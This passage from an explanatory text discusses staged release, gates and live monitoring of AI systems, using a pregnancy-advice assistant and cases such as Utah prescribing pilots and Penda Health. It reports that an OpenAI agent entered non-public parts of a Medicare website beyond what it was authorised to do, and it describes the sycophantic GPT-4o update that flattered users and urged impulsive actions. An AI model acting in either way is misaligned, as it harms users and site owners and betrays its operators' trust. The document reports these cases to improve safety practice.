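Like an overall miss rate, a single score for all messages can hide a failure in one language. Suppose a tenth of the danger-sign messages are in Yoruba, and the assistant misses none in English but 1 in 50 in Yoruba, which is 20 times the limit. Its overall rate is 1 in 500, so it still has a 77% chance of passing. If Yoruba had its own score, the release would probably halt there within two months.

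Scoring each language separately takes time. With 100 Yoruba danger-sign messages a month, even a perfect assistant would need more than five months to pass in Yoruba, and the silent trial's 2,995 messages would take 30 months to collect. The developer could release the assistant in English first and leave the nurses to answer in Yoruba until it passes in Yoruba too, rather than give in to the temptation to count the English result for both languages. Meanwhile, she could look for more Yoruba messages from other services.

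The best order probably differs between silent and live stages. A mistake in a silent trial harms nobody, so the developer can include the hardest contexts from the first day, such as voice notes and unusual spellings. For the first live release, she should choose a place where nurses can correct a miss quickly, perhaps a town with a hospital that is open all night. Success there is weak evidence of how the system will perform in a village four hours from the nearest doctor, so the village needs its own checked stage.

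The wildlife-patrol planner from earlier sections, called PAWS, shows what a second location can add. It plans foot patrols against poachers and varies the routes at random, so that poachers can't predict them. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *PAWS*, describe its first field trials in 2014, which consisted of three days in a Ugandan national park and then a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest. The trials exposed four shortcomings, most of them mistaken assumptions:

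- PAWS ignored the terrain. In Uganda it planned a route straight across a body of water, and in Malaysia it sent the patrollers up ground that was too steep.
- It treated the number of animals in each place as known and fixed, although animals move with the seasons.
- It could not work out detailed routes for a large area.
- It decided how often patrollers should cover each square of the map without checking whether any set of routes could achieve this. Every patrol starts at the base camp, for example, so patrollers can't visit the surrounding squares often and the camp's own square rarely.

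The Ugandan trial revealed the problem with water but not the one with slopes, which appeared only in the much hillier Malaysian forest. If the developers had moved to regular use everywhere after three successful days on gentle ground, patrollers in the mountains would have been the ones to discover the slope problem.

These failures did little harm because the patrollers could see what was wrong with the plan. They walked around the water and chose a gentler slope. A pregnant woman usually can't see that a reassuring answer has overlooked a danger sign, so a nurse needs to catch and correct the assistant's mistakes.

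Fang and colleagues rebuilt PAWS around a map of ridgelines, streams and river banks, which animals, poachers and patrollers tend to follow. It also uses a range of values for animal numbers, and each route starts and ends at the base camp. By August 2015 the new version was in regular use in Malaysia, and patrollers mostly followed its routes. These patrols found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers.

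The German test zones for automated vehicles, known as *Teststrecken*, restrict both where the vehicles drive and how much autonomy they have at first. Floridi and colleagues note that a set of proposals for European AI policy also recommended such zones. In their short account, manufacturers can add autonomy once trust in the vehicles has increased, but nobody can check that condition until someone specifies how far the vehicles must drive and how many dangerous events are too many. Results from a zone also apply mainly to roads like those inside it, as Waymo's trouble with freeway construction sites suggests.

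### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has more explicit gates. The state can relax a professional rule for one company, for a limited time and under supervision, to find out whether the rule needs changing. In autumn 2026 it allowed Nolla Health's AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can prescribe only skin treatments, and only to adults whose acne is not severe.

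ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot that reduces physician review in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

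The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a review process that is stricter at the start and looser later. Two physicians must approve each early prescription. Weekly reviews follow, and then a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions. However long the pilot has been running, the system can leave the first stage only if it has agreed with physicians at least 95% of the time and has never missed a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy in which it must not prescribe.

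A hundred patients are enough for a rough test of the agreement rate. A system whose true agreement rate with physicians was 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching the 95% needed to pass. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, and a system with a true rate of 96% would have about a 79% chance of passing.

The same 100 patients are a much weaker test of the hard stops. Suppose 1 applicant in 20 has a condition that should stop the prescription. The first 100 would include about five, and a system that overlooked one such person in five would still catch all five about a third of the time. The state's description mentions "hundreds of cases", which would help, but requiring a minimum number of hard-stop cases would be better. The gate for the pregnancy assistant similarly counts danger-sign messages instead of all messages.

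Patients in the pilot can ask for a human physician at any point, and the state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. After a severe adverse event, the system automatically goes back to full physician review, and the company must report the event within 24 hours. The automatic return to review is valuable because nobody has to argue for halting the pilot while the facts are still unclear.

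An older Utah pilot had to correct its criteria for moving to the next stage. In October 2025 the state agreed to let a system from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) required physicians to check renewals beforehand for the first 250 patients, afterwards for the next 1,000, and then in a monthly sample of 5–10%. It listed what the company should measure, including the system's agreement with physicians, but set no passing score.

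About 190 drugs were eligible, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). With 250 patients, the first stage averaged little more than one patient per drug, so the system could have left it without renewing many of the drugs. The state has since changed the rule, using the same remedy as keeping a separate score for Yoruba. Each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the state's approval.

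The stages have also been slow. After about three months, the renewal pilot was still in its first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, but the state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later stages.

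### A staged release in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses one of OpenAI's language models to check the officers' notes for mistakes. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one is advisory, and a red warning interrupts the officer, who still makes the final decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda introduced the tool.

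In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. This result and the officers' control over every decision gave Penda the confidence to go further. But 99 cases without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 3%. In a later trial, experts judged 11 of 1,000 pieces of advice attached to red warnings to be unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 to be somewhat so. The two reviews are not directly comparable, because they covered different versions and the later one covered only red warnings. Still, if 1.1% of the advice in 2024 had been clearly unsafe, a review of 99 cases would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding none of it.

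In January 2025 Penda gave a new version of the tool, which checks notes automatically, to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool recorded warnings but did not show them. Penda could therefore compare what happened when officers saw a warning with what happened when it was hidden.

This comparison revealed a problem in the first month, when officers who saw the warnings ended visits with an unresolved red warning only slightly less often than officers who did not see them.

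The warnings were mostly sound, so Penda began coaching the officers and showing them how they compared with their colleagues, and the rate fell substantially.

The first month also exposed a fault that testing had missed. With so many officers using the tool at once, its advice often arrived too late to be useful. Penda discovered this by watching officers at work, then rewrote the software to reply in less than three seconds on average. A silent trial on every visit would have put a similar load on the software, so recording reply times might have revealed the delay before anyone depended on the tool.

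Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then rated a sample of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

Fewer errors in the notes did not clearly lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool. The tool would have passed a release gate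 based on errors in the notes but failed one that required proof of better health.

### Who bears the early risk

Women in an early stage face faults that the developer may fix before later women use the assistant. If the assistant misses 1 danger sign in 500, about two women in the small live release get a bad reply. It seems unfair to expose them to this risk when what the developer learns from their cases mostly benefits others.

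One reply is that early users can consent. Doctronic has to tell patients that they are dealing with AI and how to complain, and patients must acknowledge this before they start. Consent means less when a frightened woman writes at night and has nobody else to ask. It also may not cover the use of the AI itself. Patients in Penda's first study agreed to the use of their data and to follow-up calls, but they did not choose whether their officer used the tool. The ethics committee required no further consent because the study did not change the care patients would have received during the rollout. In the later trial, the researchers asked patients to take part, and 322 declined.

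Safeguards are a better reply, because a staged release gives the earliest users the most protection. A physician checks the prescription beforehand for each of Nolla's first 100 patients. The most exposed person may be the 101st patient, the first to receive a prescription that no physician has seen. For the assistant, the equivalent is the first woman in the small live release. The developer can reduce her risk by having nurses read the first few hundred replies within minutes instead of later the same day. Utah also requires companies to insure themselves or carry malpractice cover, and patients keep their right to sue.

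Delaying a release can also harm people the system would have helped. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits AI Consult with helping her catch signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Supporters of AI prescribing in Utah argue that it will help rural patients who live far from a doctor.

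How much harm a delay does depends on what help women get without the assistant. Suppose overworked nurses answer 1 in 100 danger-sign messages too late. With 1,000 such messages a month, each month of delay leaves ten women with a late answer, while an assistant whose miss rate was twice its limit would miss about two. If the nurses answer everyone in time, the same assistant would add about two misses a month and prevent no late answers. The silent trial can show which case applies because it also records how well the nurses do.

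The developer should measure the tool's benefit before she argues that delay would harm patients, since a single rescued patient can make a tool look more beneficial than it is. The Penda trial's results are compatible with anything from about 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Even if the tool helps on average, the people who take the early risk may not benefit. Women in a remote district with few nurses have the most to gain from the assistant, but they are the farthest from help if it fails. A district with overworked nurses and a hospital nearby would be a fairer place to start.

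## Monitoring the system in use

Suppose the assistant has passed its gates and now receives a million messages a month, of which 20,000 describe a danger sign. The nurses can no longer read every reply, but the developer has to keep checking whether the assistant misses at most 1 danger sign in 1,000, because the messages, the clinics and the model will change.

### Turning the requirement into a live measurement

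She first needs a log that records, for each message, the text, the time, the language and channel, the reply and its delay, and the versions of the model, instructions and clinic directory in use. Without the versions, she can't tell whether a bad reply came from software she has since replaced. When a system has several components, each may keep its own log. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists such fragmented logs among the barriers to monitoring.

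Next, the developer has to find the danger-sign messages. A model can search all million, but even a model separate from the assistant's own may overlook some of the messages that the assistant misreads. If it overlooks 5% of the danger-sign messages, and the assistant misses 1 in 20 of those because they are vague, about 50 misses a month will go uncounted. The midwives should therefore also read a random sample of the messages that the search did not flag. A sample of 3,000 would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one overlooked danger sign. They should sample the rarer languages more heavily, and the developer can then weight each language by its real share of messages when she calculates an overall rate.

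A midwife can judge a reply within a day, but it takes longer to find out what happened to the woman. The table shows one way to connect each measurement to an action.

| Measurement | When the developer knows | Alarm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that arrive within two minutes | At once | Under 99% in any hour | Software gives senders a nurse's phone number, and an engineer looks for the fault |
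| Share of messages that get an urgent-care reply | The same day | Outside its usual range for two days | A midwife reads 100 recent messages in the affected language |
| A miss that a midwife has confirmed | Within a day | Any | A nurse phones the woman |
| Confirmed misses in one language | Every week | A running total reaches its alarm level | Nurses take over the replies in that language |
| Whether women sent to urgent care found it | About a week, by phoning a sample | Fewer than 95% reached an open clinic within an hour | The developer corrects the directory and tells the health authority |
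| The health of mothers and babies | Months, from hospital records | Worse than in similar districts without the assistant | The health authority decides whether the service should continue |

The later measurements are closer to what the developer cares about, but they come too late to protect the women writing now, and some never arrive. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who found that true outcomes after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

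*Statement 38*, part of the Australian government's standard for its agencies, requires agencies to track performance and drift against predefined metrics. It also requires operators to understand when, why and how to intervene. The last column of the table is meant to specify this before an alarm goes off.

### When most flags are false

Suppose the assistant misses 40 of the month's 20,000 danger signs, or 2 in 1,000, and a model judge checks all 20,000 replies. The judge catches 90% of the misses and wrongly flags 1% of the correct replies.

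The judge flags 36 of the 40 misses and about 200 of the 19,960 correct replies, so only 15% of its roughly 236 flags are real. Correct replies outnumber misses by about 500 to 1, so a small error rate on them produces more flags than all the misses do (the base-rate problem). If the developer ran the judge on all million messages with the same error rates, the 36 real flags would be among about 10,000 false ones.

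She can still estimate the true miss rate if she knows the judge's error rates. The flags come from two sources:

flag rate = 0.90 × miss rate + 0.01 × (1 − miss rate)

Solving for the miss rate gives:

miss rate = (flag rate − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01)

The flag rate is 236 in 20,000, or about 0.0118, so the miss rate is about 0.002. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate a disease's prevalence from an imperfect screening test.

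This estimate is very sensitive to the judge's 1% false-flag rate. If midwives checked the judge on 10,000 correct replies and it wrongly flagged 100, its true false-flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%. At 0.8%, the corrected miss rate would be about 4 in 1,000. At 1.2%, even a perfect assistant would produce 240 flags, so the month's 236 would be no evidence of any misses. To estimate the miss rate to within 0.5 in 1,000, the midwives would need to check the judge on about 190,000 correct replies. Even if the developer knew both of the judge's error rates exactly, chance variation in one month's flags would still leave the miss rate anywhere between about 0.3 and 3.7 in 1,000.

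It is much better to have the midwives read the flagged replies. At two minutes each, 236 replies take each midwife about eight hours. The midwives confirm 36 misses, and the nurses can phone those women. The false-flag rate no longer matters, because the midwives have removed the false flags. Dividing 36 by 0.90 gives 40 misses. The range that chance allows shrinks to between 1.4 and 2.8 in 1,000, which is clearly over the limit.

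The judge's assumed 90% catch rate still needs checking. If the judge catches only 60% of misses, there were 60 that month. The confirmed misses can't be used to check the rate, because the judge caught all of them. A second judge built on a different model can help. If the midwives confirm 30 of the second judge's flags, and the first judge had also flagged 27 of those, then the first judge caught 90% of the misses that the second one found. But this figure will be too high if both judges wrongly pass the same soothing, fluent replies. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues note that model judges tend to favour long answers and answers from their own model, and recommend a judge from a different family than the model it assesses.

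The developer might also have the judge check each reply before the assistant sends it, and replace any flagged reply with advice to seek urgent care. Misses would fall from 40 to 4. About 9,800 women with harmless questions (1% of them) would get an unnecessary warning, which may be acceptable. But the judge would then be part of the system, and it could not count the remaining misses because they are the ones it fails to flag. She would need another judge, or midwives, to count them.

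### Detecting drift

A miss rate can rise because the messages change or because the right answers do. These changes need different kinds of monitoring.

The developer can detect changes in the messages without judging any replies, by comparing the languages, message lengths and symptoms in this month's log with last month's. With a million messages a month, though, almost any change is statistically significant, even one that hardly matters, such as a rise in the share of Yoruba messages from 10% to 10.1%. Messages from a few hundred women describing the first symptoms of a new outbreak would barely change the totals, but could matter a great deal. The alarm should therefore depend on whether a change could affect the replies.

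The women also change how they ask questions. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect people to keep adapting their questions as they gain experience with a model, long after they have learned how to use it. A woman who has had 50 good answers may start sending two words instead of two sentences.

The right answers can change without any sign in the log. Suppose the health ministry lowers the temperature at which fever in pregnancy counts as an emergency. Women send the same messages and the assistant gives the same replies. The judge still applies the old guideline, so it passes replies that are now wrong. The flag rate stays the same while the true miss rate rises. Someone has to keep a list of the guidelines behind the 25 danger signs and check them regularly for changes, and the midwives should judge their samples by the current guidelines rather than by the judge's instructions.

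It also helps to send the assistant the same few hundred stored messages every night. If it starts to handle them differently, the software has changed, perhaps because the supplier updated the model. If it handles them as before while the live results get worse, the cause is more likely to be a change in the messages the women send.

Small increases in the miss rate are hard to see in weekly counts. If a tenth of the danger-sign messages are in Yoruba, there are about 500 a week, and an assistant at its limit misses one every two weeks. Two misses in one week mean little. Two misses a week for a month mean a lot. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such small excesses:

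S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of confirmed misses in week t, and S_t is the running total. The allowance k lies between the weekly number of misses the developer accepts and the number she wants to detect. The alarm goes off when the total reaches h. Suppose k = 1, h = 4, and the first six weeks have 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and 2 misses. The total is then 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the alarm goes off in week six, although no week had more than three misses.

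The total can never fall below zero, unlike the running score used to decide whether to widen the release. Without that floor, a year of good replies would push the total far below zero, and the assistant could miss many danger signs before the total climbed back to zero.

A higher h gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real problem. The table gives the average number of weeks before an alarm for the Yoruba messages, with k = 1 and assuming the midwives see every miss.

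| Alarm level h | Misses 1 in 1,000 (a false alarm) | Misses 1 in 500 | Misses 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 weeks | 8 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 3 | 174 weeks | 15 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 4 | about 630 weeks | 23 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| 5 | about 2,250 weeks | 34 weeks | 3.9 weeks |

Raising the alarm level from 3 to 4 hardly delays the alarm for a severe fault. But if the assistant's miss rate is twice the limit, the alarm comes eight weeks later, and the assistant misses about eight more women in that time. The developer could use two levels, with a midwife investigating at 2 and the nurses taking over at 4. The developer can then tolerate a false alarm every year or so at the lower level, because investigating it takes a midwife only a few hours.

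### When the average hides a failing group

Suppose an update has made the assistant worse in Yoruba since it passed its silent trial. Of the 40 misses, 10 are among 18,000 English danger-sign messages and 30 are among 2,000 Yoruba ones. The overall rate of 2 in 1,000 doesn't show this difference, but a chart for Yoruba alone, with the alarm level set at 4, would have an 87% chance of raising the alarm in the first week.

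The average can even improve while every group does worse. Six months later, many Yoruba speakers have given up on the assistant:

| | English danger-sign messages | Misses | Yoruba danger-sign messages | Misses | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 18,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 30 | 2.0 in 1,000 |
| Six months later | 19,200 | 12 | 800 | 16 | 1.4 in 1,000 |

The miss rate has risen slightly in English, and in Yoruba it has risen from 15 to 20 in 1,000. But the overall rate has fallen by 30%, because some of the women who get the worst replies have stopped writing. *Statement 38* tells agencies to check for this by looking for missing data, such as groups of people who aren't using the system.

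The judge's errors can also hide a failing group. Suppose there are 10 misses in English and 30 in Yoruba. If the judge catches 90% of the English misses but only half of the Yoruba ones, the midwives will confirm 9 in English and 15 in Yoruba. Correcting both counts with the English rate would give about 17 Yoruba misses instead of 30, so the developer needs a separate error rate for each language.

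Separate charts also mean more false alarms. With 30 combinations of language and channel, each as busy as Yoruba text, an alarm level of 4 would produce a false alarm on one of the charts about every 21 weeks, and a level of 3 about every six weeks. The developer can't monitor every possible group this closely, so she has to decide which groups matter most, probably those most likely to get bad replies and least able to get help elsewhere.

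Monitoring can't settle which definition of fairness to use. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for US courts. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false-positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer, using the same data, replied that the tool met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group.

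### Finding faults that nobody listed

All these measurements concern faults that someone has already defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for faults that no one has defined yet. Model judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse, then assess whether something ChatGPT did might have caused it. They group the faults they find into themes. The search covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

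Some of the faults would be hard to find in a test. One user felt a strong earthquake and asked where it was centred. The model confidently described a different earthquake and stuck to its answer when the user objected. Another user waited hours because the model had promised to work in the background, which it could not do. A third ran a spreadsheet macro from the model and lost all their data, because the model had guessed what an ambiguous request meant.

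Violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models were about twice as likely in conversations where the mood worsened. Reviewing these conversations should therefore find more violations than reviewing a random sample of the same size, but most violations may still be in other conversations. If the mood worsens in one conversation in ten, those conversations contain only about 18% of the violations.

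To check the judges, Sheahan compared their findings on three models with what users and OpenAI already knew about those models. The judges found the known differences, such as GPT-5's less casual tone. In a separate evaluation, more capable judges did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o1. Bad behaviour was more common in that evaluation than in real traffic, so a smaller share of the judges' flags is probably correct in real use. Most of the assistant's flags are false for the same reason.

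Watching for worsening mood would work poorly for detecting the assistant's most dangerous fault, false reassurance. A woman with a bad headache who reads that this is normal in late pregnancy will probably feel better, and may even thank the assistant. Worsening mood could reveal other problems, such as a closed clinic or a question the assistant kept repeating. But the developer should not reward the assistant for keeping women cheerful, since false reassurance does this very well. OpenAI uses mood only to choose which conversations to examine, and does not train its models to improve users' mood.

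### What European law requires

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them in use. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. It must actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The provider must also have a written monitoring plan.

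The monitoring duty in Article 72 will have little practical effect for another year, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and what they must do. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The regulation did not postpone Article 72 itself, but until those dates a provider has no requirements to monitor against. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so a European version of the assistant might fall under the earlier date.

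The regulation also dropped a compulsory template for monitoring plans. The European Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first rules apply. Technical standards are late too. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

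Systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to drift, because a system can become dangerous when its users or a guideline change, even if its design stays the same.

### What practitioners find difficult

For their report, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these numbers add up to 216.) The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories, each shown here with a question for the assistant.

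| Category | A question for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still recognise the danger signs? |
| Operations | Do replies arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Do women understand the replies and act on them? |
| Security | Can someone make it reveal another woman's messages? |
| Compliance | Does it follow health and privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do fewer women attend antenatal visits? |

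Practitioners at the workshop said they lacked trusted standards, performance baselines, good data on correct answers, and reliable ways to detect drift. Human factors made up a larger share of their comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. The comments were taken from notes and reflect the opinions of people who chose to attend, so they don't show how common each problem is. But several of these problems would affect the assistant directly.

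**Privacy.** The developer needs the log to investigate misses, but it also records who is pregnant, who is bleeding and who doesn't want her husband to know. Removing names isn't always enough, because the times and details of messages can identify someone. The developer could delete the text after three months and keep only the verdicts, but then she couldn't check old replies against a new guideline or test a new model on the old messages. To check for unequal treatment, she may also need sensitive data such as ethnicity. The 2026 EU regulation lets more organisations process such data to detect bias, but only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with safeguards.

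Vadlamani and colleagues point out that nobody sees a whole AI system. The company that supplies the language model knows when it changed the model, but may not know that pregnant women depend on it. The developer sees the messages and replies. Only the hospital knows which women arrived too late, and it probably doesn't know what the assistant told them. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues want developers to track a product's drift and stability, and the organisations that adopt it to monitor users' safety. They warn that separate data stores may hinder this. Privacy law and contracts can also prevent companies from sharing their logs. A simple first step would be for midwives to ask every woman admitted with a complication whether she had messaged the assistant and what it had replied.

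Workshop participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Others may not know that they can report a problem, or may find it too much trouble. A woman who got a falsely reassuring reply may never learn that it was wrong, and one who lost her baby may not want to write to the assistant again. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore think complaints alone are unlikely to be enough. The developer can phone a random sample of women who described a symptom and then stopped writing. *Statement 38* suggests face-to-face interviews and watching people use the system, which may reveal more than surveys do.

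Several participants mentioned the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified people. A small charity may find it easy to read the flags. With 50,000 messages a month, 1,000 of them about danger signs, the same judge would raise about 11 flags, which a midwife could read in under half an hour. The charity's larger problem is that it has so little data. If its assistant missed 1 in 500 of the messages about danger signs, it would miss one woman every two weeks, and the chart with k = 1 and the lowest alarm level would take 46 weeks on average to raise an alarm. Charities that use the same model and similar instructions could pool their confirmed misses to find a shared fault sooner, though this wouldn't help with a fault in a language that only one of them serves.

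Somebody also has to be free to act on the alarm. If a charity's only midwife doesn't work at weekends, the software could send Saturday's messages to a staffed helpline after an alarm. Without a helpline or a nurse to take over, the midwife won't find out which women to phone until Monday.

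## Learning from incidents

An incident is an event in which the deployed system caused or nearly caused harm. The developer monitors the assistant to learn how often it fails, and she can study a single incident in detail to find out which of her requirements was wrong, missing or untested.

### One incident, from report to new release

Suppose a hospital midwife asks every woman admitted with a complication whether she messaged the assistant. On a Tuesday, one woman says she did. She is 33 weeks pregnant, and on Sunday evening she wrote that her baby was moving less. The assistant replied that at ten weeks it was too early to feel movement, so she waited. Her baby is well, but the delay could have been fatal. The midwife reports the time, the phone number and the exact reply, so the developer can find the conversation in the log.

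The developer has to contain the fault before she understands it. If she halts the assistant, she would need more than 300 nurses to answer a million messages a month. She could instead roll back the update from six weeks ago that lets the assistant remember earlier conversations from the same number, but the previous version overlooked danger signs that women described over several days. She decides to narrow the scope of use by having two nurses answer all messages about the baby's movements, about 6,000 a month. This restriction may be too narrow if the fault affects other symptoms, so she plans to review it the next day. She also saves a copy of the whole system before anyone changes it.

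Next, she tries to reproduce the failure on the saved copy. She sends the woman's message 100 times by itself and gets 100 correct replies. When she includes the stored conversations from that number, 97 of 100 replies are wrong. She removes the conversations one at a time, and the fault disappears when she removes one from Friday. In that conversation, somebody wrote that she was ten weeks pregnant and felt sick. A nurse phones and learns that the woman's younger sister, who shares the phone, wrote it.

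This failure was easy to reproduce once the history was in place. If the assistant had failed on only 1 attempt in 1,000, the developer would have needed about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A hundred correct replies would therefore not have shown that the midwife was mistaken.

The failed assumption, which nobody had written down, was that each phone number belongs to one woman. Its failure also led the assistant to violate the requirement that it never show one sender's messages to another, because the reply revealed the younger sister's pregnancy. The developer's check for such leaks compared phone numbers, so it missed this one.

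Suppose that 1 danger-sign message in 5,000 gets a wrong reply for this reason. A silent trial of 2,995 danger-sign messages has a 55% chance of including none of them. The fault adds only 0.2 misses per 1,000, so the assistant could fail about four women a month and still be within the limit set by the written requirement. The log contains nine other phones with two due dates. Nurses call them and find five more women who received advice meant for somebody else, none of whom had complained.

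The developer now needs a new requirement, preferably that the software never give the model a stage of pregnancy that the sender has not stated in the current conversation. An engineer can check this in ordinary code. If she instead set a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 for shared phones, a zero-failure test would take 62 years at four relevant messages a month.

She then adds the sisters' conversation to her regression tests, stored cases that every later version must pass, to check that old faults haven't returned. The original conversation alone would be a poor test, because a narrow repair could handle it but still fail on a mother and daughter, or on one woman's second pregnancy. She writes variants in each language and withholds some from the engineers who make the repair.

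Finally, the repaired assistant returns to the silent trial, because the earlier test results came from a different system. It must also go through the stage in which nurses check every reply, because it now asks women how many weeks pregnant they are, and a silent trial can't show whether they answer. If it asks this in 15% of conversations and 2% of those women stop writing, the nurses would see about 15 unanswered questions among 5,000 messages. In full use, about 60 women a month with danger signs would get no advice, 15 times as many as the original fault affected. The developer therefore changes the assistant so that, if a symptom would be a danger sign at any stage of pregnancy, it first tells the woman to seek urgent care and then asks how many weeks pregnant she is.

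### Why silence is weak evidence

Suppose women or their relatives report 1 miss in 20. If the assistant misses 40 danger signs in a month, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. If it misses 10, the chance is 40%.

At its limit, the assistant misses 20 of the month's 20,000 danger signs, and the developer hears nothing 36% of the time. At twice the limit, she hears nothing 13% of the time. One silent month is only 2.8 times as likely at the limit as at twice the limit. Three silent months in a row are about 22 times as likely, which would be fairly strong evidence that the assistant is at the limit rather than twice over it, if she knew the reporting rate. But if people report only 1 miss in 200, three silent months are just 1.4 times as likely, so she needs to know how often people report before she can learn anything from their silence.

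A small fault can stay hidden for a long time. Mix-ups between women who share a phone cause four misses a month, so if only one miss in 20 is reported, the first report would take five months on average to arrive.

Reporting rates also differ between groups. Suppose there are 10 misses a month in English and 30 in Yoruba, and people report 1 in 10 of the English misses but 1 in 100 of the Yoruba ones. The developer should expect about one English report a month and one Yoruba report every three months. If she decides what to repair first by counting reports, she will start with English, even though it has fewer misses.

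For the same reason, a rise in reports may be good news. If the developer adds a button for reporting bad advice and complaints triple, the assistant has not necessarily become worse. She can estimate the reporting rate by taking misses she found in other ways and checking how many of those women had also complained. If 2 of 36 had, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

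### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff clearly saw the problem. They changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

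Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's mathematics, coding and general conversation. Its safety tests mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It also gave the update to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These results were mostly good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

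OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, but no evaluation in the release process measured it. A larger trial with users would probably not have helped. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and the trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so people who enjoy flattery would reward it in both training and the trial.

OpenAI has since added flattery tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce small updates as well as large ones. The flattery tests address a fault that has already occurred. Acting on testers' impressions may matter more, because an experienced tester can notice that something is wrong before anyone has named or measured it.

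### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked it to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics. The agent had difficulty finding them and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. It was an experimental model for internal use, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI says the agent did not access individual patients' records.

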